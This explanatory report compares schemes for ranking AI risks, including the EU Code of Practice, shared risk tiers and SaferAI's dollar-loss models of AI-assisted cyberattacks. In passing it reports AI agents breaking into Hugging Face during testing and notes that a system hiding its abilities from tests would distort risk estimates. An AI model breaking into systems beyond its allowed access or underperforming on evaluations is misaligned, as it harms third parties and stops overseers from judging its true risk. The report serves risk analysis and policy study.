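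MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* criticized the second draft for listing risks to fundamental rights, such as surveillance and images of child abuse, only among the "other" risks that providers had to consider. It also objected that the draft gave providers too much freedom to judge when election interference was serious enough to count.

The final text only partly meets these objections. A company must consider fundamental rights when it draws up its list of risks, and the description of harmful manipulation mentions them. But if the company concludes that its model's effect on privacy isn't systemic, it needs no tiers or other acceptance criteria for privacy. If it considers an additional risk systemic, it may still use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but it must use tiers for the four risks the Code specifies.

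Leaving discrimination to other laws is defensible because the Act has separate rules for hiring software, but the same choice is harder to defend for concentration of power. The expert panel ranked power centralization fourth by severity, and more capable models could plausibly make it worse, so it seems to fit the definition about as well as manipulation does.

The Commission may also interpret the duties as covering more than the four listed risks. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that when enforcement began, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside those four risks.

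### Shared tiers

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's discussions of common tiers with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It argues that society accepts the combined risk from all AI companies, while each company considers only its own. If 15 companies each accepted a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1.5% a year (1 − 0.999¹⁵).

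Their tiers would depend on expected harm. A 1% chance of serious harm and an 85% chance of trivial harm might both be acceptable, while a 5% chance of the serious harm and a 95% chance of the trivial one might both be unacceptable. For risks that nobody can quantify well, companies would use scenarios. The top tier would be the full scenario, and signs that part of it was happening would put a system in a lower tier. Companies would use tiers based on capability only as a last resort. The Code nearly reverses this order, because it requires capabilities in every tier and makes risk estimates an optional addition.

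Caputo and colleagues think cyberattacks are a good risk to quantify first. Security teams have long measured this risk, many victims report attacks, and AI will probably cause small harms in weakly defended systems before it causes large ones in well-defended systems. A biological attack may come without smaller harms as a warning. They think damage to fundamental rights is hard to quantify at all.

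Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose a compromise in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which the Oxford memo cites. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, then use that limit to set its capability thresholds. It would rely mainly on those thresholds because risk estimates are still unreliable. In the hospital example, a limit of one extra success in 200 attempts would let the model raise the success rate from 2% to 2.5%. The company would look for the test score at which a model has that effect and set the threshold there.

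This seems the most practical approach for now, since the company can still use capability tests but has to explain why the threshold is where it is. It doesn't settle who chooses the limit, which Caputo and colleagues call a political question that governments have so far left to the companies. They suggest surveying the people who would bear the risk. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the memo, now chairs the scientific panel that advises on the Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

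### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

US aviation rules limit the chance of each kind of failure that prevents safe flight to one in a billion per flight-hour. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, that allows a yearly chance of 3 in a million for each kind. If 100 kinds of failure could prevent safe flight, the total could reach 3 in 10,000. The risks allowed by a limit for each AI model would add up in the same way, so regulators would need to know how many models contribute to the total.

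Under the UK's nuclear limits, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This middle band is useful because a company can't stop improving just because it has met the upper limit.

But these numbers would be far too lax if regulators applied them to each person's risk from AI. Suppose AI has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people. Spread over 8 billion people, the risk to each is about 1 in 800,000 a year. That is one-eightieth of the unacceptable level and only slightly above the broadly acceptable one, yet few people would accept a 1% chance each year of such a disaster. A limit for AI would therefore have to cover the chance of a large disaster as well as the risk to an individual.

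The evidence is also much weaker for AI than for aircraft. Engineers can test an aircraft part thousands of times, and its chance of failing doesn't depend on anyone trying to defeat it. But attackers using an AI model change their methods when a safeguard stops them.

### Signatories and enforcement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the code's signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In the summer of 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The legal duties also apply to companies that don't sign, which have to show in some other way that they comply. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

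The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The earlier date is more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents AI providers. One set of requests concerned safety, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. The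 office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the Code's chairs had called for a year earlier.

After the summer's incidents with AI agents, the Commission took a harder tone. On 11 September a spokesman said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October, Constantin (2026) cited a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reached.

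The office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, still described investigations as a possible next step. The investigation reported in October was therefore probably an informal inquiry. Virkkunen also said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press.

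The chapter requires lighter checks while a model is still being tested, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its duties apply during development, but it requires a full assessment only before a model goes on the market and in certain later situations. Until then, a company may rely on simpler tests at points it chooses, unless the results show that closer examination is needed. A model could therefore do damage during testing before its developer has fully checked it against any tier.

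## Quantitative models of AI risk

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company may rate the risk of a cyberattack as "moderate" without estimating how many attacks there will be or what they will cost. The Code calls for state-of-the-art methods, but there is no consensus on what these are, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The paper is based partly on a workshop with 22 experts.

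Some researchers want to replace words such as "moderate" with numerical estimates of harm. If fraud and sabotage each have an expected yearly loss in dollars, anyone can rank them by comparing the two amounts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) divides risk modeling into building a detailed scenario of how a harm would happen and estimating the risk.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

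The approach comes from the nuclear and aerospace industries. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale attempt to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure by splitting it into smaller failures. Suppose a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation and the backup pump fails to start 1 time in 100. If the two failures are independent, they would happen together about once in 100,000 years, which is too rare to measure directly.

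Analysts find these combinations with two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one failure, such as the burst pipe, and shows what could happen depending on whether each safety system works.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) that probabilistic risk assessment needs changes before it can work for AI. Engineers assessing a plant can list its pumps and valves and look up how often each fails, but nobody can split a language model into parts in this way. Fine-tuning or a new release can also change the model's behaviour after the assessment.

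Their framework therefore starts from "aspects" of the system instead of components. Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, handle its payments. The aspects fall into four groups:

- capabilities, such as writing a convincing email
- domain knowledge, such as how banks check a transfer
- affordances, such as permission to send money
- impact domains, the areas of life that harm could reach, such as customers' savings

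For each aspect, the assessor looks for harm that the agent's competence or incompetence could cause. An agent that writes emails well could help a thief deceive a supplier, while one that reads them badly could pay a forged invoice. The assessor then traces pathways forward from the permission to send money and backward from the lost savings. Working backward can reveal a pathway that the assessor would miss by starting from the agent's best-known skills.

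*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) quotes a formula for the likelihood of harm that multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if they do. With invented values of 90%, 10% and 2%, the result is 0.18%, or about 1 in 560. The formula suits misuse better than accidents, which can cause harm without anyone misusing the capability, as when an agent pays a forged invoice by mistake.

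A figure like 0.18% suggests more knowledge than anyone has about a harm that has never occurred. Wisakanto and colleagues instead place likelihood and severity in broad bands that span orders of magnitude, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A matrix combines the bands into ten risk levels, and a report card lists the results for all assessed risks. The bands reflect the uncertainty, but they share a weakness with other risk matrices. If both bands are tenfold wide, two risks in the same cell can differ almost a hundredfold in expected harm. The framework is therefore more reliable for separating minor harms from disasters than for ranking disasters.

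*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each of six catastrophic risks as a pathway from a hazard, through an event, to a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Even without numbers, these pathways can help a regulator look for points where someone could intervene, but they don't show which of the six risks is worst.

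### Calculating an expected loss

Murray and colleagues' method produces a figure in dollars. Most of them work at SaferAI, the non-profit that grades developers' safety frameworks. An invented example, in which ransomware gangs lock small firms' files and demand payment, shows the main steps.

The researchers first choose which scenarios to model. The types of attacker, target and attack in their lists can be combined in 560 ways, so they keep a few scenarios that are realistic, have been common in the past, and in which AI has a clear role.

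They then split the scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. For example, 50 gangs making 4 attempts each would make 200 attempts a year. An attempt succeeds only if the gang gets into the network (50%), avoids detection (60%), reaches the important files (40%) and locks them (50%). Each percentage is the chance that a step works if the earlier ones have. Multiplying the four percentages gives a 6% chance that an attempt succeeds.

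These figures form the baseline, which assumes that AI gives attackers no real help. The researchers estimate them from incident reports and past cases, and an expert reviews them. To test whether reviewers simply accept what they are given, the researchers altered three of the twelve probabilities sent to one expert, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is reassuring about him, but such a small test is weak evidence about other reviewers.

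The researchers then link each factor to AI performance by choosing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and asking experts what a given score would mean for that factor. A typical question is how likely a gang would be to complete a step if it had full access to an AI system that could reliably solve a certain task but nothing harder. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. They first work alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. Each answer includes a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies in that range.

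Suppose the experts conclude that current AI would raise the chance of getting in to 75% and the chance of avoiding detection to 80%, with the other steps unchanged. The chance of success doubles to 12%. They also expect 60 gangs to make 5 attempts each:

| Invented figures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 300 |
| Chance of success | 6% | 12% |
| Loss per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
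| **Expected yearly loss** | **$24 million** | **$72 million** |

The marginal risk is therefore $48 million a year.

Experts give a range for each factor, so a computer runs the calculation many times. In each run it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. The results form a spread of possible losses.

That spread shows how unsure the experts are about the average annual loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. An attack that happens once in 20 years and costs $1 billion has an average loss of $50 million a year, but the actual loss is zero in most years and $1 billion in a year when the attack happens. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, extreme losses, and they recommend modelling those risks separately.

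### Nine models of cyberattacks

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of attack. It divided each into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and measured AI's ability with two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies paid people to find.

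The table shows the direction of change from the baseline to the best AI of October 2025. Skill ranges from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states).

| Attacker's skill | Scenario | Expected loss with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice fraud by email | Largest proportional rise |
| 2 | Data theft and extortion | Rise |
| 2 | Selling stolen access | Rise |
| 3 | Overloading online services | Rise |
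| 3 | Ransomware against small firms | Rise |
| 3 | Ransomware against large firms | Fall |
| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Rise |
| 4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Rise |
| 5 | State espionage | Fall |

AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The October 2025 setting corresponded to AI that solved 55% of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. A second setting assumed AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and the estimated losses were again much higher. AI has become much better at hacking since October 2025, as OpenAI's tests of Astra showed, so the second setting may now be closer to reality.

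The two falls are suspicious, since attackers can always choose not to use AI. Part of the explanation is that the estimators expected AI tools to mislead attackers or slow them down. The other part comes from the arithmetic. For quantities such as damage, the researchers fitted a distribution whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

If the most likely damage is $2 million and the range is $1 million to $15 million, the mean is (1 + 8 + 15) / 6 = $4 million. If an estimator keeps that most likely value for attacks with AI but narrows the range to between $1 million and $3 million, the mean drops to $2 million. AI then appears to halve the damage, although the estimator thinks a typical attack costs the same as before. Murray and colleagues found that their estimators often narrowed skewed ranges in this way.

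### Who made the estimates

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware attacks on small firms. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. That model alone required about 50 estimates from each person, with two rounds of estimation. For the other eight models, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates while playing five security experts. One human specialist then checked its answers for implausible values.

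The researchers collected estimates from both human and simulated experts for the small-firm model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the human estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

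This matters for any ranking of the nine scenarios. If someone used the human estimates for small-firm ransomware and the simulated ones for the rest, ransomware could move up the list just because people rather than an AI model had answered the questions. Using simulated estimates throughout avoids that problem but makes the whole ranking depend on one AI model. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, because the tool that estimates the danger is built in the same way as the systems being assessed.

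The human estimates also have problems. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline figure and gave a value with AI that was a third of it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%, while quantities such as the number of attackers have no upper limit.

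### What drove the increases

The researchers used logarithms to divide each change in risk among the four factors, because the factors multiply. In the invented ransomware example, attempts rise by a factor of 1.5 and the chance of success by a factor of 2, so the risk triples. Attempts account for log 1.5 / log 3, or 37%, of the increase, and the chance of success accounts for the other 63%.

No single factor dominated across the nine models. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main driver. The reasons in the simulated experts' responses were that more attempts would increase the risk of arrest and require more equipment. Among the steps of an attack, AI helped most with getting into a network, running harmful code there and causing the final damage, though the pattern varied between scenarios.

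The researchers also looked for signs that AI would lead attackers to choose bigger victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware, where AI increased attacks on small firms much more than on large ones. For infrastructure, the number of attackers rose more at large sites, but successful attacks rose more at small ones.

These results are more useful to a security team than a single total, because a company can spend its money on keeping intruders out if it learns that most of the increase comes from the first step. But the nine models leave out defenders' reactions because they assume attackers will adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assume that attackers get past the AI developer's safeguards, so they estimate the risk before safeguards rather than the residual risk.

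### How one input changes the order

Suppose the invented ransomware scenario competes for funding with a second invented scenario, sabotage of power plants. Without AI, there are 4 sabotage attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, and a successful attempt causes a loss of $100 million. The expected loss is $20 million a year. With AI, there are 6 attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success, so the expected loss rises to $60 million. The marginal risk from sabotage is therefore $40 million a year, and ransomware ranks first because its marginal risk is $48 million.

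If the success rate of AI-assisted ransomware is 10% instead of 12%, the expected loss becomes 300 × 0.10 × $2 million = $60 million, and the marginal risk falls to $36 million. Sabotage then ranks first. A single expert could easily consider both success rates plausible.

Safeguards can also reverse the order. If they kept AI from half the ransomware gangs but from none of the saboteurs, the marginal risk of ransomware would fall to about $24 million, while that of sabotage would stay at $40 million.

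### Missing scenarios, thin data and linked steps

Nine models cover a small part of 560 combinations, and the selection favours attacks that have happened before. Murray and colleagues defend this selection for forecasts of the next 12 months because they expect entirely new kinds of attack to be a small part of the total in that period. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought many current models in effect give lower bounds on risk, because every omitted scenario would add to it.

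If a lower bound on risk exceeds the limit that a company or regulator has set, that is enough reason to stop a release, but a lower bound under the limit doesn't justify approving one. Comparing lower bounds also doesn't show which of two fields is riskier. If modelled cyberattacks cost $500 million a year and modelled biological attacks cost $300 million, biological attacks could still be worse if their models leave out more of the harm.

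The data for the baseline are also poor. Criminals don't publish their failures, and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputation, so estimates of the chance of success at each step are mostly guesses informed by a few reports. As attackers adopt AI, the baseline will become harder to observe because fewer attacks will happen without AI.

Another problem is that the steps of an attack are linked, because an AI model that is good at one step is probably good at the others. Suppose each of four steps has a success chance of either 40% or 80%, with equal probability, depending on how capable the model turns out to be. The average is 60%, so if the steps are treated as independent, the attack's chance of success is 0.6⁴, or 13%. But if the model is either good at all four steps or bad at all four, the chance is either 0.8⁴ (41%) or 0.4⁴ (2.6%), which averages 22%. Assuming independence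 would therefore understate the risk by about two-fifths.

The method accounts for some of the links between factors. The experts estimate every step for the same level of AI ability, and each run of the simulation uses one expert's answers throughout, so an optimist's estimates aren't mixed with a pessimist's. Other links are missing. For example, a higher chance of success should attract more attackers, but the models don't include that effect. Adding such links soon becomes impractical because someone has to estimate each one from the same thin data, and the number of possible pairs rises from 10 with 5 factors to 45 with 10.

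For this reason, a more detailed model isn't necessarily more accurate. Several workshop participants doubted that the available data justified extra detail, because it can make a result look precise even when small changes in weak assumptions would change it greatly. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help with relative questions, such as which risks to deal with first. That seems too optimistic for the eight scenarios without human estimates, because narrower ranges alone can turn a rise into a fall.

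### Harms without a price

The nine models measure only economic damage, although an attack on a hospital or a power station can also kill people. The models could include deaths, since these can be counted, but harms to people's rights are harder to include.

Suppose biased hiring software wrongly rejects a nurse, who loses $5,000 in pay, and a surgeon, who loses $50,000. A ranking by financial loss would treat the surgeon's case as ten times as serious, although both had the same right to fair treatment. Putting a price on that right also implies that a large enough profit could justify violating it. Counting violations instead of dollars avoids pricing the right, but it doesn't determine how many invasions of privacy are as bad as one death.

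Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for bias or for effects on the labour market. This limit is sensible, but if someone uses the results as a general ranking of AI harms, readers could easily assume that discrimination is missing because it matters less.

One solution is to deliberately keep some harms out of the calculation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* favours firm guarantees against events that are unacceptable in any amount, combined with probabilities for other risks. The EU's ban on social scoring works in a similar way, since a company can't escape it by showing that the expected damage is small. Somebody still has to decide which harms to exclude, and estimates of expected loss can't settle that.

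### The case for using numbers anyway

People who avoid numbers still have to decide which risks to address, but their assumptions are harder to see. Two experts who call a risk "significant" may have very different amounts in mind. If they instead give estimates of $30 million and $300 million, they can compare their inputs and may find that they disagree only about the number of attackers, which they can then investigate.

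Quantitative predictions can also be proved wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase losses tenfold and consistent records show no increase, Murray and colleagues would count that as strong evidence against the model. In practice, such results are harder to interpret because AI, attackers and defences all change at once. They therefore also want to publish predictions ahead of controlled experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI.

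A ranking of risks may still be sound when the dollar estimates behind it are unreliable. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and checking whether they produce the same ranking. For example, if one model estimates $20 million for fraud and $80 million for sabotage, and another estimates $5 million and $15 million, the amounts differ widely but sabotage ranks first in both. Weather forecasters already combine models to get better-calibrated forecasts.

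Agreement between models is good evidence only if the models can be wrong in different ways. Two models that use the same benchmark, experts or AI estimator can agree because they share a mistake. The field is still small, and several researchers who recommend this approach also built the methods they discuss.

A simpler check is to vary each input across its plausible range and see whether the order changes. The order of the invented ransomware and sabotage scenarios does change, so a report should call them tied. Where even rough dollar estimates are impossible, broad categories may be enough. The UK's National Risk Register, for instance, uses standard scores for likelihood and impact to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

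### Biological attacks and loss of control

The SaferAI researchers started with cyberattacks because there were already incidents to learn from. They believe their method could also cover the other three risks named in the Code of Practice. In 2026 Jackson and colleagues set out the problems that modelers would have to solve for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for some kinds of loss of control, but did not propose a complete model for any of them.

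The near absence of past biological attacks provides some information about their likelihood. Thirty years without a certain kind of attack would make a yearly chance above 10% unlikely, because at 10% the probability of such a record is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. But the same record is consistent with a yearly chance of 5% or 0.1%, and those figures lead to very different policies. Fewer experts also know both biology and AI than know both cybersecurity and AI.

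Murray and colleagues cite 2025 work by Luca Righetti that avoids part of the problem by making conditional estimates. Righetti starts from a hypothetical test result, such as AI enabling an additional 10% of science students to complete a difficult laboratory task, and estimates how much this would raise the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. Such estimates can be made before the test takes place, but they still depend on judgments about how many people would want to attack and how often they would fail for other reasons.

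Loss of control has no baseline, since people can't lose control of an AI system in a world without AI. All of the risk is therefore marginal risk, and the method can't start from historical rates. Cybersecurity researchers can share a catalogue of attack steps, but according to Jackson and colleagues, no equivalent exists for loss of control, manipulation or biological weapons. Without one, two teams could divide the same scenario into different steps and have no easy way to compare their results.

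Jackson and some of the same colleagues have proposed a different kind of model, so far for cyberattacks. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. The network links AI's abilities with the strength of defences to estimate the chance that the risk crosses a set threshold, rather than following one attack from start to finish. But a standard network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

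All these models underestimate risk if tests understate what an AI system can do, a weakness they share with capability thresholds. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of such errors, once included in a model, would outweigh all the other inputs. Understated test results are a particular problem for loss of control, because a system that hides its abilities is part of the danger being estimated.

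## Where the hierarchies agree and disagree

The quantitative models estimate losses from cyberattacks in dollars but don't yet cover loss of control. The other schemes have gaps too, in different places. This table follows five risks through seven schemes:

| Scheme | Discrimination in hiring | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Concentration of power | Environmental harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
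| Expert panel, by mean severity | Outside the top five | Joint first | Outside the top five | Fourth | Outside the top five |
| EU AI Act, levels for uses | High-risk | No place | No place | No place | No place |
| Canada's questionnaire | Points for effects on rights | No place | No place | No place | Points for effects on the environment |
| China's draft standard | Depends on the application | Depends on the application | Depends on the application | No clear place | No clear place |
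| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No place | High or Critical | Studied, without a level | No place | No place |
| EU Code of Practice | Company decides | Tiers required | Tiers required | Company decides | Company decides |
| SaferAI's nine models | No place | Dollar estimates | No place | No place | No place |

Some of these matches are loose. The panel rated discrimination of every kind and combined cyberattacks with weapons, and its closest entry to loss of control was misalignment. Canada's questionnaire covers only government systems. Under China's draft, an operator grades its own application, so a company that gains power through a hundred products would grade each product separately, and no grade would cover the company's power.

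The AI Act leaves ransomware attacks out of its risk levels, which is different from ranking them low. The levels apply to companies that document what their systems are for, and a ransomware gang is unlikely to do that. Other laws already ban the attacks, and a separate chapter of the Act covers models that could assist them.

The schemes agree most about cyberattacks. The experts ranked them joint first, OpenAI tracks them, the Code requires tiers for them, and SaferAI's researchers chose to model them first. This agreement is some evidence that the risk is serious, but the same people worked on several of the schemes. Malcolm Murray, who helped build the nine cyberattack models, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the Oxford memo on shared tiers and co-led the World Internet Conference's report, are both co-authors of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Many of that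 paper's co-authors also sat on the expert panel. Cyberattacks are also easier to test and count than most other AI risks, so schemes that require measurement are more likely to include them.

### Unit, criterion and purpose

Concentration of power ranks fourth with the experts but has no level in most of the other schemes, mainly because they rank one use, system or model at a time. A company can become dominant through thousands of lawful sales, none of which is dangerous by itself, so assessing each one separately will not reveal the overall risk. Environmental harm is also hard to detect this way. Canada's questionnaire includes a question about it, but a program that sorts benefit claims uses little electricity compared with all the world's data centres, so the truthful answer for almost every system is that the effect is small.

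A risk's rank depends as much on the criterion as on the unit. Environmental harm is outside the panel's top five by mean severity, yet it ties for the highest chance of catastrophe if governments and companies take reasonable measures. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* puts its chance without such measures at 17%, which would equal that of competitive dynamics. But the article wrongly names fraud as the experts' top concern, so its 17% figure is not very reliable.

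The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* is a web page that lets readers sort the panel's ratings by mean severity or by the chance of catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* adds a third measure, the chance of at least substantial harm. Its worked example is a risk with a mean severity of 2.55 out of 5, which looks middling, and a 50% chance of at least substantial harm, which looks alarming. The risk's 5% chance of catastrophe would put it near the bottom of the panel's list.

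Other criteria don't use the panel's scale. An unfair rejection violates an applicant's rights even if she finds a better job the next week, which is a good reason for a law that protects rights to cover hiring software. OpenAI looks for immediate or irreparable harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, whereas an employer can usually reconsider an applicant. The World Internet Conference gives weight to harm that has already happened. It considers misuse, false content and failures of critical systems the most pressing problems, and notes that real-world exposure to catastrophic risks is still limited. By that criterion, voice-cloning fraud ranks above loss of control.

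Many of these choices make sense given what each hierarchy is for. A law needs categories that a company can apply before it sells anything. A release decision needs a test result that can stop a launch, so OpenAI has reason to insist that a risk be measurable. The same requirement would be counterproductive for research funding, because a foundation that copied OpenAI's main list could overlook risks that nobody can measure, and those may need the money most.

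### Facts and values

One way to sort the remaining disagreements is by whether they would persist if both sides accepted the same probabilities and consequences. If the two sides would then rank the risks in the same order, their disagreement was about facts.

How likely people are to lose control of an AI system and how much AI helps ransomware gangs are both factual questions, but the second is easier to answer because ransomware attacks leave victims and records. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports more disagreement about risks without a record of past cases, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization. More research could narrow these disagreements, though there might be no decisive evidence about loss of control until it happens.

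Other disagreements would remain even with perfect information. Suppose everyone accepts that a hiring system will unfairly reject 10,000 people next year, and that a hacking model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 1,000 deaths, which is one expected death. Someone who cares most about fair treatment could still rank the hiring system first, while someone who cares most about avoiding disasters could rank the hacking model first.

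Leaving a risk off a list until somebody can measure it well is a value judgment, even if it is true that nobody can do so yet. If that judgment is wrong, the people exposed to the risk suffer the harm.

### Risk factors listed beside harms

A further problem is that the expert panel's list mixes harms with their causes. The study defines competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, and governance failure as rules and oversight that don't keep up with AI. Neither injures anyone directly, so both are risk factors in the sense used here. Dangerous capabilities are closer to a hazard. Chin classifies model capabilities as hazards because people can use the same capability for medicine or weapons, but accepts that the line between hazards and other risk sources is partly subjective.

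Suppose a company rushes a model to market because a rival is about to launch one. The model is excellent at hacking, but no law requires the company to test for this, and a gang uses the model to shut down hospitals across a continent. An expert could reasonably count the resulting deaths under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. If this chain of events has a 6% chance, it could account for 6 percentage points of the risk estimate for each of the four categories.

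Each estimate may still be correct, but it is a mistake to treat the four as separate problems. Suppose a foundation divided $10 million among the panel's top five risks in proportion to their chances of catastrophe. Competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks would together get $6.6 million. If those three entries described exactly the same danger, and the foundation counted it once at the highest of the three estimates, they would get $4.1 million. They probably overlap only in part, so their proportional share should be between those two amounts.

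Removing the causes from the list would end the double counting, but it would also hide some of the best places to act, since slowing a race could reduce several harms at once. Influence mapping keeps the causes and shows what they lead to, but it doesn't measure how much each one matters.

### Ranking by contribution to total risk

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a measure for this in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk factor raises the total chance of such a catastrophe, even if it would not cause one by itself. His best-known example is war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive such a war, but it could lead countries to build more dangerous weapons and stop cooperating against other threats.

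The contribution of a factor F to the total risk is

P(catastrophe, with F at its present level) − P(catastrophe, with F at its lowest achievable level).

The same calculation works for catastrophes that fall short of ending humanity's prospects. These figures are invented, and assume that at most one of the three catastrophes happens, so that their chances can be added:

| Chance of catastrophe | With an AI race | Without a race |
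|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 3% | 2% |
| Biological weapon | 2% | 1% |
| Loss of control | 4% | 1% |
| **Total** | **9%** | **4%** |

The race ranks first, although it causes no deaths directly, because ending it would remove the most risk, 5 percentage points. If the race continued, preventing every loss-of-control catastrophe would remove 4 points, preventing every cyber catastrophe would remove 3, and preventing every biological catastrophe would remove 2.

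The four contributions add up to 14 points, more than the total risk of 9%, because the 5 points from the race also appear under the harms it contributes to. A government can use such figures to rank its options, but it can't add them up or treat them as shares of a whole.

Acting on the order also changes it. Loss of control contributes more than cyberattacks while the race continues, but once the race ends, it contributes 1 point and cyberattacks contribute 2. Anyone using this kind of order therefore has to recalculate it after every major success.

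The comparison also depends on Ord's phrase "lowest achievable". If diplomats could at best halve the race's effect, the race would contribute 2.5 points, less than the 4 points for loss of control. But nobody can prevent every loss-of-control catastrophe either, so a fair comparison needs a realistic limit on how much each can be reduced.

The right-hand column of the table is the hardest to fill in, because nobody has observed a world with today's AI and no competition to build it. The expert study can't supply these numbers, since its mitigation scenario assumes action against all risks at once. It doesn't show how much the risk of a cyberattack would fall if the race to build AI slowed down and nothing else changed. Researchers could ask experts this in a follow-up survey, and the answers would be more useful for ranking causes than a severity score for the race.

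### The case against a single order

Ranking risks in a single order requires a common measure of harm, which may not exist. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asks how many deaths are as bad as systematic voter suppression but doesn't give a number. It uses a shared scale anyway in order to include both kinds of harm.

Ranking risks by scoring each kind of harm separately still requires someone to choose how much weight each kind gets. Suppose discrimination in hiring scores 9 out of 10 for harm to rights and 0 for deaths, while a cyberattack scores 2 for rights and 6 for deaths. If w is the weight on rights and 1 − w the weight on deaths, discrimination ranks first when 9w is greater than 2w + 6(1 − w), or w is above about 0.46. No experiment can show whether the right weight is 0.4 or 0.5, so anyone who publishes a single order has made a value judgment about the weights,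 perhaps without noticing.

Some pairs of risks avoid this difficulty. An attack that closes ten hospitals for a week is worse than an equally likely attack that closes one of them for a day, whatever the weights. The objection therefore rules out a complete order that everyone must accept, but still allows a partial one.

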